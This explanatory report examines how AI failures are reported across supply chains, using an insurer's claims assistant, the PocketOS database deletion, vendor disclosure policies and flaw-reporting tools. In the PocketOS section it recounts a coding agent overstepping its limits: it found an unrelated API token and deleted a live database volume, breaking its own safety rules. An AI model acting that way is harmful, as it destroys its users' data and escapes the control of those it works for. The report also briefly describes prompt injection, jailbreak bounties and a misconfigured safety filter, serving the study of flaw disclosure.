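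> 6. If the Vendor cannot rule out the model as the cause, it will report the failure to its supplier and share the supplier's answer as far as its supplier contract allows.
> 7. The Vendor may use a notice to investigate, repair and test its service, but not to train models. A notice is not an admission of fault.

If a claims handler spots the wrong exclusion and corrects the summary before deciding anything, the insurer doesn't have to send an individual notice. If the handler writes a refusal letter and a supervisor stops it, the insurer must send one, because the error has already contributed to a decision. If the letter goes out and the policyholder never complains, the clause may have no effect, because neither company knows of a failure to confirm, and only the test claims can reveal the problem.

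The error limit is therefore important but hard to set. Suppose the assistant misstated exclusions in 1% of summaries when the parties signed the contract, and the model update raises this to 2%. The insurer runs 200 test claims a week. If errors occur independently and two are enough to exceed the limit, the worse model would exceed it in about 91% of weekly runs, but the original model would also exceed it in about 60%. If it takes five errors to exceed the limit, false alarms fall to about 5% of runs, but the chance of catching the worse model falls to about 37%. A larger test set would improve this trade-off but create more work for the experts who check the answers.

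Once the insurer sends a notice, the vendor can compare the old and new models on the same claims. If the old model gets them right, the errors probably came from the update and began on its date. The vendor can return to the old version if the platform still offers it, and the insurer can recheck every claim it refused after the update. They can do all this without the model developer's help.

A permanent repair might require the developer's help, which the clause doesn't guarantee. The vendor has to forward the report, but the developer can treat it as feedback and doesn't have to respond. If the developer does explain what went wrong, its confidentiality terms may stop the vendor from sharing the explanation.

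### Contracts with public bodies

Governments buy enough AI to write their own terms. The European Commission's public-buyer network has published model contractual clauses for AI procurement, last updated in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They bind a supplier only if a public body chooses to put them in its contract. Under these clauses, a supplier that has reason to think its system no longer meets the agreed requirements must correct it and inform the public body. Accuracy is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so a serious rise in wrong answers could trigger this duty even without a security breach. The clauses are therefore a better starting point for the insurer than a data processing addendum, but the insurer would still have to add deadlines and define a reportable error.

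In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies what to include in their AI contracts. In memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025 and applied to new solicitations from that autumn, OMB directed agencies to seek notice before vendors add new AI features to a service. In M-26-04, a December 2025 memorandum on language models, it directed agencies to obtain from vendors a way for users to report outputs that violate the government's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes factual accuracy, so federal employees should have a channel for reporting some wrong answers, though this does not guarantee a fix. The memoranda bind agencies directly but vendors only through their contracts.

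The General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed another AI clause in March 2026. A proposed clause creates no duties by itself, so an agency that wants to rely on it has to check that its contract includes the final version.

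## What happens to a report when several companies supply the system?

The insurer's contract gives it one company to complain to, the software vendor that sold it the claims assistant. That vendor has to work out whether the fault is its own. If it isn't, the vendor has to pass the report up the supply chain to companies that know less about the insurer and may not have the records they need.

### Why the cause is hard to find

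Suppose the assistant tells a claims handler that a policy excludes burst pipes, when it really excludes only slow leaks. At least four different faults could put that sentence on the screen:

- The developer's new model misreads clauses that mention two kinds of water damage.
- The platform cuts off long documents, so the model never receives the page that covers burst pipes.
- The vendor's search tool fetches an old edition of the policy.
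- The insurer uploaded a scan with a page missing.

The handler sees the same wrong sentence in each case. The errors began after a model update, which suggests that the new model caused them, but the vendor may also have rewritten its prompts to suit that model in the same week.

A fault can also arise when a prompt instruction that was harmless with the old model meets a new one. For example, the vendor's prompt may always have limited summaries to three sentences. The old model ignored the limit when a policy was complicated, but the new one obeys it and leaves out the distinction between leaks and burst pipes. The developer could fairly call this an improvement because the model now follows instructions better, and the vendor could fairly reply that its prompt worked until the developer changed the model. Either company could fix the fault, but the vendor could do it in minutes by rewriting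 one line of the prompt.

The usual way to find the cause is to change one part of the system at a time. The insurer can replace the scan with clean text. The vendor can check which documents its search tool fetched, or send the same prompt and documents to the old model. Each test needs repeating because the model's answers vary. If the model misreads this policy 30% of the time, a single rerun will probably look fine, but ten reruns have about a 97% chance of producing the error at least once.

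The vendor can run most of these tests, but the insurer can run very few because it can't see the prompt or choose the model version. That makes the vendor the right company to tell first, even if the model turns out to be at fault. But the vendor has an incentive to blame the model for its own bug, and the insurer can't easily check. The vendor may also find it easier to work around a real model fault by adjusting its prompt than to persuade the platform to investigate. The workaround helps the insurer, but the developer never hears of the flaw, and customers of other vendors keep getting wrong summaries.

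### What each company can see and do

In the insurer's supply chain, each company has contracts only with the companies next to it. The table shows each company's likely position when the assistant misstates an exclusion.

| Company | Has contracts with | Can see | Can reproduce the fault | Can fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Vendor | Its own documents and the finished summary | Only by asking again in the product | Bad scans; how staff check summaries |
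| Application vendor | Insurer and platform | The full prompt, the fetched documents and the answer, if it logs them | Yes, and it can compare model versions that the platform still offers | The prompt, the search tool and the choice of model |
| Platform | Vendor and developer | Traffic, error codes and the model version; the text only if its settings and contracts allow | Only with the full request | Hosting faults, such as cut-off documents |
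| Model developer | Platform | Possibly nothing about this request | Only with the full request | The model |

The insurer and the developer have no contract, so neither owes the other an answer. The insurer may not be able to complete the developer's support form. OpenAI, for example, asks for the request ID of the call that went wrong, which in this chain would be in the vendor's logs.

The developer is better able to investigate a report when the vendor buys access from it directly, because the requests then pass through the developer's own systems. The privacy settings determine whether the developer can still read those requests a week later.

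### Privacy settings and missing evidence

Customers often confuse two privacy settings. Under a *no-training* setting, the supplier may store prompts and answers for a while but may not train models on them. Under a *zero-retention* setting, the supplier keeps neither the prompt nor the answer once it has returned the answer.

An insurer has good reasons to want zero retention. Claim files contain addresses, bank details and sometimes medical records, and thieves can't steal data from a supplier that never stored it. But if a claims handler reports a bad summary three days later, the developer has no copy of the prompt or the answer. A request ID might still help the developer find the time of the call and the model version, but not the text. The developer also can't search past conversations for the same error at other companies, which would be a quick way to find out how widespread the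 flaw is.

A no-training setting removes much less. If its contract allows access for debugging, the developer can still read a stored conversation and reproduce the fault. It can't train the model on that conversation, but it could write new examples with similar clauses and train on those.

These settings also depend on contracts between suppliers. Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS used, offers a Privacy Mode. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Cursor updated its security page in June 2026 to state explicitly that it does not train on user data in this mode, and that its contracts with model providers help protect the data. A Cursor customer therefore relies partly on agreements that it did not sign and probably can't read. New team members inherit the setting, so an employee who finds a fault may not know that it is on.

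The best remedy is probably for a company close to the failure to keep the evidence. The insurer's vendor could store each full request for 30 days and send a single one upstream when the insurer agrees. The insurer could also write an imaginary policy with the same two clauses about water damage. If the assistant gets that wrong too, everyone in the chain can share the example. The imaginary policy works only if the wording of the clauses triggers the error, rather than something else in the claim file.

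### How many reports reach the developer

Reports can be lost each time one company passes them to the next. In an example with invented numbers, the insurer's staff notice 80 errors in a year that come from the model. The insurer reports errors to the vendor, the vendor to the platform, and the platform to the developer, but half of the valid reports are lost at each step. The vendor hears of 40 errors, the platform of 20 and the developer of 10, or one in eight of those the staff noticed.

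Reports can fail to get through even when nobody behaves badly. A handler may be too busy to write up an error, the vendor may change its prompt and close the ticket, or an engineer at the platform may rerun the example once and get a correct answer.

If each hand-off also takes five working days, the developer hears of an error three weeks after the handler noticed it. If the assistant gets ten summaries wrong a week, it will produce 30 more wrong summaries before the developer begins to investigate.

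If the insurer could report directly to the developer, only one hand-off would remain. The developer would hear of 40 errors instead of 10, and after one week instead of three. But the insurer can't send the vendor's prompt with its reports, so the developer wouldn't be able to reproduce all of the errors. If it could reproduce only half, it would have 20 usable reports, still twice as many as reach it through the chain.

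Direct reporting would also bring the developer complaints it can do nothing about. Suppose the staff notice another 160 errors caused by bad scans or the vendor's search tool, and the insurer reports half of them. In the chain, the vendor and the platform each stop three quarters of the misdirected reports that reach them, but nobody filters reports sent directly to the developer.

| Route | Reports about the model | Misdirected reports | Time to reach the developer |
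|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vendor and platform | 10 | 5 | 15 working days |
| Directly from the insurer | 40 | 80 | 5 working days |

The developer would get four times as many valid reports but would have to read eight times as many in total. A developer with thousands of business customers might reasonably prefer to receive reports through the chain.

The developer may need only one good report of each flaw, but sending more reports may not make it much more likely that one arrives. If ten reports of the same flaw each had an independent one-in-eight chance of arriving, the chance that at least one arrived would be about 74%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, because a vendor that never forwards model faults will hold back all ten. If each company in effect makes one decision about the flaw, the chance stays at one in eight however many handlers complain. A vendor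 that routinely forwards suspected model faults would therefore do more good than a customer that reports the same fault many times.

The insurer could combine the two routes by reporting to the vendor first, then sending a copy to the developer, with the full request attached, once the vendor's tests pointed to the model. The vendor would have to agree to reveal its prompt, which it may regard as a trade secret.

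### The PocketOS deletion

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 involved PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and the database's host, Railway. PocketOS's founder, Crane, named all four companies in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway confirmed its part in a blog post, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anthropic features Cursor as a customer in *A conversation with Cursor on building coding agents for professional developers*.

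Railway hosted PocketOS's data and not the model, so it was not a platform as the tables above use the term. It was outside the AI supply chain, but it was the company that could restore the data.

On Friday, April 24, the agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of a system that programmers use for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway. It searched for an API token, a code that lets software log in, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane says PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. The agent deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held the live database, and the newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

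Crane says he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, and its head of solutions within ten minutes, in public messages on X. Cooper replied that such a deletion shouldn't be possible. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping these businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

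He also published a long account of the incident on X, which drew more than 6.8 million views within days (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered the data. Cooper told ABC News, Leib's outlet, that the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. If so, PocketOS spent most of the outage waiting for its report to reach someone who knew how to restore the data, even though it was Railway's direct customer. Crane later said that Cooper stepped in as soon as he found out, which is hard to reconcile with Cooper's early reply on X. Perhaps Cooper didn't realize from the first messages how much data was missing.

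#### What Crane could not see

Railway disputes two parts of Crane's detailed account. Crane wrote that the deletion destroyed the backups along with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane also wrote that every Railway token gives full access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane probably described accurately what he could see, but a customer can't see a host's off-site backups.

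Crane also published the agent's explanation of its behaviour, which listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a model's explanation of an earlier action may not match what led to it. If Cursor kept logs, they would be a better source, since they could contain the instructions the agent received and the commands it ran.

Outsiders confused the companies' roles. Mallett (2026) wrote in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor. Leib described Cursor as Railway's product and attributed Railway's new safeguards to Cursor. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere (Cursor's parent company) and Anthropic as developers, but includes Railway's software only among the systems involved. Readers of that list might not realize that Railway made the most important repairs.

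#### What each company changed

Railway made the most changes. Customers already had 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website, but deletions requested by software took effect at once. Within days of the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour grace period to deletions requested by software. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers choose a token's level of access.

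Railway could have learned of the flaw earlier. On April 13, 11 days before PocketOS lost its data, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same software command. No AI agent was involved. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) asked on Railway's support forum whether the company could recover the data. A Railway employee answered that this kind of deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The forum later marked the thread as solved because nobody had added to it. The employee had answered the question, and the customer had not suggested a change to the product. But the answer described the same gap that Railway closed after Crane's post, and nothing in the thread suggests that anyone told the engineers about it.

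There is no comparable public record for Cursor and Anthropic. Crane's account does not mention a report to either company. He blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off the question of how responsible the model was. When the data came back, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026). Both very likely heard of the deletion through the publicity, if not earlier, since ABC News asked them for comment.

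Cursor later introduced a setting, *Auto-review Run Mode*, that might have prevented the deletion. In this mode, an agent's actions run immediately if they are on an approved list, and some others run in an isolated environment. A second AI agent checks the rest and can allow them, look for another approach or ask the user. Cursor advertises the mode as safer and as requiring fewer approval prompts, and does not mention PocketOS. It is unknown whether Anthropic changed anything in response.

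#### What other customers learned

Crane's post also warned Railway's other customers. One of them, sungkhum, read it and asked Railway in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether it would fix the problems. The company confirmed the new two-day grace period.

The repair covers only one way of losing data. In a later thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased a database's contents with a command inside the database asked for the recovery that PocketOS had received. The reply was that the two cases were very different. PocketOS's agent had deleted a volume, which is part of Railway's infrastructure, and Railway keeps safeguards for that. Both customers had lost a live database, but the host's help depended on whether the deletion took place in its infrastructure or inside the database.

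### Whether the pattern is general

PocketOS is only one case, and it is unusual because few customers can get millions of people to read their complaint. Other research supports parts of the pattern but does not measure how many reports get lost between companies.

In a study of Microsoft's cloud services, Yan, Chen and colleagues found that misdirected reports are common even within one company. A Microsoft engineer can pass such a report to a colleague in the same system, but a vendor that receives a report meant for a model developer has to open a new ticket with another company and may need its customer's permission to share the details. Reports are therefore probably lost more often between companies.

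Application vendors, which customers usually tell first, may also be the least prepared. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the published security policies of 264 AI vendors. The vendors that made clear which AI flaws they accept reports about were typically model developers, while companies that sell generative AI applications typically did not mention AI flaws. Security policies are only a rough guide to how a company handles wrong answers, but the result suggests that the clearest instructions often come from the companies furthest from the customer in the supply chain.

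A report that reaches the developer directly may not lead to a fix either. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told the makers of several commercial language systems that a single invisible character could disrupt the systems. The researchers received little response, and most of the makers did not fix the weakness at the time. Piao and colleagues also cite proposals for relays that would pass a report along the supply chain, so that the person who finds a flaw would not have to identify every company affected.

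A report needs fewer hand-offs between companies when one company supplies more of the system. According to the AI Incident Database, a user reported on Reddit in July 2026 that Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, had wiped a live database. Anthropic makes both the tool and the model, so it could examine the agent's instructions, its permissions and the model's behaviour together. The user would still have had to go to another company for the data, because the database ran on that company's service.

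## Which AI failures do vendors' security programmes accept?

A customer that reports a wrong answer may struggle to find anyone who has to read the report. People who find security flaws are better served, because the software industry has spent about three decades working out how to handle their reports. Many AI vendors use the same methods, but those methods are designed to stop attackers, and an insurer's assistant can misstate a policy exclusion without anyone attacking it.

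### How software companies handle security flaws

In *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a security flaw in a program reports it privately to the vendor and publishes it after an agreed delay. The delay gives the vendor time to fix the flaw before criminals can learn about it from the publication, and the planned publication gives the vendor a reason to act on the report promptly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up the release of software patches.

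Vendors encourage such reports partly through *vulnerability disclosure programmes*, which tell outsiders where to send reports and what they may test. A *bug bounty* also pays for valid reports. Piao and colleagues cite evidence that bounties increase the number of reports, often at a lower cost than a vendor's own security work.

A *safe harbour* is a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the programme's rules. Researchers want one because most anti-hacking laws are older than the idea of hacking for good, as the disclosure project disclose.io points out in *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards & Tools*. A business that only uses a product and reports what went wrong should rarely need this protection. The insurer might need it if it hired someone to test whether claimants could manipulate the assistant.

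A *CVE number* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifies one publicly known vulnerability. It helps a customer that reads about a flaw in two places tell whether both reports describe the same flaw, and whether its vendor has already fixed it. Authorised organisations issue the numbers, and Microsoft does so for its own products.

If a flaw affects many vendors, the finder can ask a coordinator to contact them. The best-known coordinator is probably the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which also helped establish how coordinated disclosure works.

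### A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

This process worked much as intended for CVE-2025-32711, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an outsider obtain a company's information.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Researchers at the company Aim Security find the flaw and report it to Microsoft |
| April 9 | Microsoft reserves a CVE number |
| May | Microsoft fixes the flaw on its own servers |
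| June 11 | Microsoft publishes the CVE record |

The January date comes from heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, and the April and June dates come from Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). The evidence for the May fix is weaker because it comes from a post on Norton's community forum, *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. According to heise online, Microsoft took about five months to fix the problem, which fits the June notice better than a May fix.

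*CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers did not need to do anything. It published the notice only for transparency.

Because of coordinated disclosure, Microsoft's customers used a product with a critical flaw for months without knowing. Delaying the warning is usually justified, because an early one would also help attackers find the flaw.

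The same delay would make little sense for the insurer. Knowing that an assistant confuses slow leaks with burst pipes is of little use to criminals, but other insurers could start checking their summaries as soon as they heard about the problem. If the assistant gets ten summaries a week wrong, a five-month delay would mean more than 200 wrong summaries at this insurer alone.

CVE records are also an imperfect fit for AI products. They normally list the affected versions of a program, but the Copilot record gives no version number, presumably because customers of a hosted service all use whatever version the vendor is running. Longpre and colleagues add that once the vendor has changed such a service, outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw in it.

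### What 264 AI vendors accept

The best evidence on AI vendors' programmes comes from Piao and colleagues, who identified 264 distinct vendors from nine AI-related product lists by Gartner, a market research company. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy on bounty platforms, through search engines, on the vendor's website, and in the standard file where websites publish their security contacts.

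Of the AI vendors studied, 96 (36%) offered no apparent way to report a vulnerability. Another 40% ran bug bounties, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 21 vendors provided little more than an email address.

Only 48 vendors, or 18%, mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among model developers, 48% ran a disclosure programme that covered AI, compared with 17% of other AI vendors.

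Policies that mentioned AI also tended to be better in general. Of these, 67% contained a safe harbour and 65% specified how quickly the vendor would respond, compared with 18% and 31% of policies that did not mention AI.

A vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept reports of AI failures. Piao and colleagues classed 115 vendors as silent on AI, including Cursor, whose coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. But Cursor had patched AI vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker run code through its agent. Only seven vendors explicitly rejected all AI reports. Still, customers can't tell from a silent policy whether anyone will look at their reports.

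Piao and colleagues then counted how often the policies listed each type of AI flaw as in or out of scope. The table shows a selection of these counts rather than percentages, because the percentages in the paper's summary and main text differ slightly.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
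| Model extraction (copying a model by questioning it) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in what a model reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small because most policies list only a few types of failure, but the pattern is clear enough. Vendors accept a flaw when it breaks a familiar security rule, such as who may read which data, and mostly exclude it when the model says something wrong. A claimant who hid instructions in a document would be exploiting a prompt injection flaw, which more policies accept than exclude. The misstated exclusion is closest to hallucination, which one vendor's policy accepted.

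The insurer's report might have a slightly better chance of being accepted as "harmful output". Priceline, a travel company, defined this to include misleading responses, and a summary is misleading if it says a policyholder lacks cover they have paid for.

#### How well the policies match public incidents

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved vendors in their sample. Content safety problems, such as discrimination, toxic language and misinformation, made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems.

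The gap is real but hard to measure with these two figures, because one counts incidents and the other counts vendors. A few large vendors could cover many of the incidents by changing their policies. OpenAI alone accounted for about a fifth of the company mentions and excluded misinformation at the time. The database also relies heavily on news reports, which are more likely to cover a chatbot that insults someone than a vulnerability that a vendor quietly repairs.

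The study was also limited to what vendors wrote. It did not examine what they did with the reports they received, and the researchers could not see the rules of private bounties. Gartner's lists also favour established products, so a small firm that builds an insurance assistant on someone else's model might not appear on them. Piao and colleagues suspect that such firms are further behind.

They make a fairly modest recommendation to application vendors. A vendor should either run its own programme and forward relevant reports to the model developer, or disclose whose model it uses and direct people to that developer's policy. The second option would work for a security researcher but less well for the insurer, which can't see the prompt that the developer would need.

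### Are the exclusions reasonable?

Vendors gave Piao and colleagues written reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight wanted evidence that the flaw affected security, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five would not accept flaws they could not reproduce, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the problem.

Wrong answers have no security effect, which is a good reason to keep them out of a security programme. Few security engineers can tell, for example, whether an insurance policy covers a burst pipe. But the vendor still needs another channel for those reports. Eight vendors in the study, including OpenAI and GitHub, kept AI issues out of their main programmes but offered an unrewarded alternative, such as a form or an email address. Google has a dedicated bounty for AI vulnerabilities and asks people to report content problems inside the product, according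 to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

"Expected behaviour" is less convincing. All language models make mistakes, so a vendor can reasonably expect some summaries to be wrong. That doesn't mean the vendor expected the error rate to double after an update, or the errors to cluster in policies with two clauses about water damage.

Whether a vendor can reproduce a failure depends mostly on the evidence in the report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) recommends that a report about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears. The vendor then knows roughly how many times to rerun the prompt before concluding that nothing is wrong.

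The claim that an AI flaw can't be patched is often true in the narrow sense that the developer can't simply correct a faulty line of code. The developer may have to retrain the model, and can't be sure that the error will disappear. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats a problem as a security vulnerability only if, among other conditions, a specific technical fix exists. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. But a report can be useful even without a patch, because the developer can warn customers and the application vendor can change its prompt or return to the old model.

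Keeping bounties narrow is also practical, because almost anyone can get a chatbot to say something wrong. A vendor that paid for each example would soon run out of money or staff. Even ordinary bounty programmes now struggle with the volume of reports. GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme after a flood of AI-generated reports, as Hale (2026) reported in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

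#### OpenAI's safety bounty

Piao and colleagues collected policies up to August 2025, and at least one vendor has since widened its scope. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers, for example, AI agents that carry out forbidden actions at scale, according to Infosecurity Magazine. By then, OpenAI had rewarded reports of 409 vulnerabilities through its older security bounty in almost three years.

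The new bounty still excludes jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language. OpenAI may pay for a flaw that isn't on the bounty's list if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*. The insurer could easily show harm, since policyholders lose money when it refuses valid claims. Remediation steps would be harder to provide, because the insurer doesn't know why the model makes the mistake.

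### An experiment with 495 hackers

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a public experiment that tested whether a bounty could handle flaws beyond security. It ran for two days in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, and targeted OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope, so participants had to show that OLMo's behaviour did not match its documentation. The 495 participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

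A panel from the institute and its partners judged each report on whether the problem was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the documentation. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, most often because the participant had shown a single example of a known weakness instead of a systematic failure.

Many participants were used to ordinary bounties, which pay for a single successful break-in, and were frustrated when the panel rejected single examples. During the first day, the panel added a $50 prize for interesting single examples alongside a $500 prize for systematic ones. The $50 prize kept people interested but also produced a flood of jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the panel had stopped paying $50 for those. One security engineer objected when the panel rejected his single examples and again when it stopped paying for jailbreaks, but he later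 won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus.

Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice and that some of it was invented, even though the model's documentation could be read as supporting that use. The institute changed the documentation to exclude legal advice but did not repair the model. The change seems modest, but it would at least warn a law firm thinking of building on OLMo.

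The panel also discovered a mistake in how the organisers had connected OLMo to a separate safety filter. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to refuse instead of blocking the answer. This made jailbreaks easier, and the participants could not see the setting. An application vendor could easily make the same kind of mistake, and its customers would probably blame the model.

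A business customer can make a much stronger report by showing a pattern of errors rather than a few examples. Suppose the insurer's vendor has accepted that 1% of summaries will be wrong, and a weekly run of 200 test claims produces four errors. If errors occur independently, at least four would appear in about 14% of weeks even if nothing had changed. But 16 or more errors in four weeks would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The insurer also needs a written standard to compare the errors with because, as McGregor and colleagues point out, nobody can show that a model violates its intended purpose if the vendor has never stated one.

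The event differed considerably from ordinary business use. Most participants attacked the safety filter, few had specialist knowledge of a field such as insurance, and the judges were in the same room and could explain what they wanted. McGregor and colleagues expect that vendors with a wider range of users will need more varied expertise to judge reports.

### A standard report and a coordination centre

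The DEF CON event covered one model from one institute. Longpre and Appel summarise a March 2025 proposal by 34 authors for a system covering the whole industry. The group was mainly concerned with independent researchers, who often don't report flaws or tell only one developer, even though similar models tend to share the same weaknesses.

"In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough" proposes a standard flaw report that describes the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. It also recommends that developers extend bounties beyond security and offer safe harbours to testers. Terms of service that forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can otherwise deter honest testing.

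Longpre and Appel's most ambitious proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and send them to everyone affected along the supply chain, including developers, hosting services and application makers. It would also set the delay before publication and handle requests to extend it. The insurer doesn't know whose model it uses, and such a centre could solve that problem, but only if the centre knew. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that it is difficult to list every product that contains a given model.

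#### FLARE-AI

Some of the same people then built part of this system. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found that they differed in almost every respect. Only three allowed anonymous reports. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted more detail.

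The FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) form first asks whether harm has already occurred, whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If the report involves such material, the form does not accept the material and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. The answers to the other two questions determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, but reporters can fill in up to 30 to give more detail.

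The FLARE-AI form accepts every type of flaw, including misstated exclusions. It produces a machine-readable file, and the reporter can download it or choose who should receive it from a list of developers, public databases and coordinators. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the system named in the report.

One possible recipient is VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center's system for handling vulnerabilities. Staff review the report and, if they think it justified, arrange disclosure with the affected developers, vendors and integrators. They can also issue CVE numbers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. VINCE comes closest to the proposed coordination centre, though an organisation experienced in security may not want to investigate insurance summaries.

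FLARE-AI, a public reporting service, launched on July 1, 2026. WIRED covered it that day in an article titled *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, according to a 2026 notice of the same title from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

At launch, FLARE-AI was a demonstration that delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, as Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Reports for any other organisation had to be sent another way. The paper by Longpre and colleagues might suggest a more complete service, because it describes automatic delivery to a choice of dozens of organisations.

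There is also little evidence yet on whether it works. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, and their comments led to changes such as an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model. Longpre and colleagues don't say how many reports were received or flaws fixed, and they leave the effect on reporting rates to future research. None of the 32 organisations they consulted was a bank, insurer or hospital that might report failures as a customer.

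The insurer could still use FLARE-AI. It should send the imaginary policy with the two water clauses instead of a real claim file, because a copy of the report may end up in a public database. It could choose "unknown" for the model, but the form would then have less information for suggesting recipients. The insurer's software vendor would probably not be on the list, so the insurer would have to report the failure to that vendor separately.

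## What does a vendor do after it receives a report?

After the insurer sends its report, it has little control over what happens next. The vendor has to decide whether the report deserves attention, reproduce the failure, find the cause, limit the damage and warn other customers. The vendor can give up at any of these steps, and the insurer may never learn which one.

### Triage

A vendor first *triages* reports, sorting them by validity, severity and who must act. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification of AI incidents, so one vendor might rate a misstated exclusion as serious and another as trivial.

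Problems that a vendor rates as low severity can take a long time to resolve. In the Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, low-severity incidents took the longest because engineers often left them open. High-severity incidents generally took longer than medium-severity ones. A report of one wrong summary would probably get a low rating, but the insurer can improve its chances of a higher one by explaining that the error led it to refuse a valid claim.

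The vendor may also suspect, sometimes correctly, that the customer is at fault. Chen and colleagues attributed 14.1% of the severe incidents to customers who used the service incorrectly. If the insurer has already ruled out a bad scan, it should say so in its first message.

### Why one report looks like noise

Suppose a fault affects one request in 5,000. A customer that makes 1,000 requests a day will get a bad answer about once in five days, and its staff could reasonably take this for an ordinary mistake. But if 500 such customers use the same model, the fault produces 100 bad answers a day.

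The vendor may still miss it, because customers report only some of the errors they receive. Suppose they report five of the 100 errors each day, and the vendor already gets about 100 complaints a day about all kinds of wrong answers. If complaints arrive independently, the daily total typically varies by about 10, so nobody would notice five more. Over 30 days, the extra 150 complaints would be hard to explain by chance. The vendor could notice much sooner by counting each type of complaint separately. If it normally gets one complaint a day about misstated exclusions, a rise to six would be obvious.

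*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting system based on this idea. Anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience at any time. The organisation running the reporting system would combine the reports, look for patterns, and act on the kinds of pattern it had decided were serious. Bug bounties, by contrast, typically deal with each report separately.

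Either the vendor or a business customer could run such a system. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a hospital collects reports about an AI tool that writes notes of medical appointments. If the tool repeatedly makes mistakes about pregnancy complications, the hospital tells the vendor and gives its maternity staff temporary guidelines. The insurer could do the same with its claims handlers' corrections. It would see far fewer errors than the vendor, but it could act on them without waiting for anyone else.

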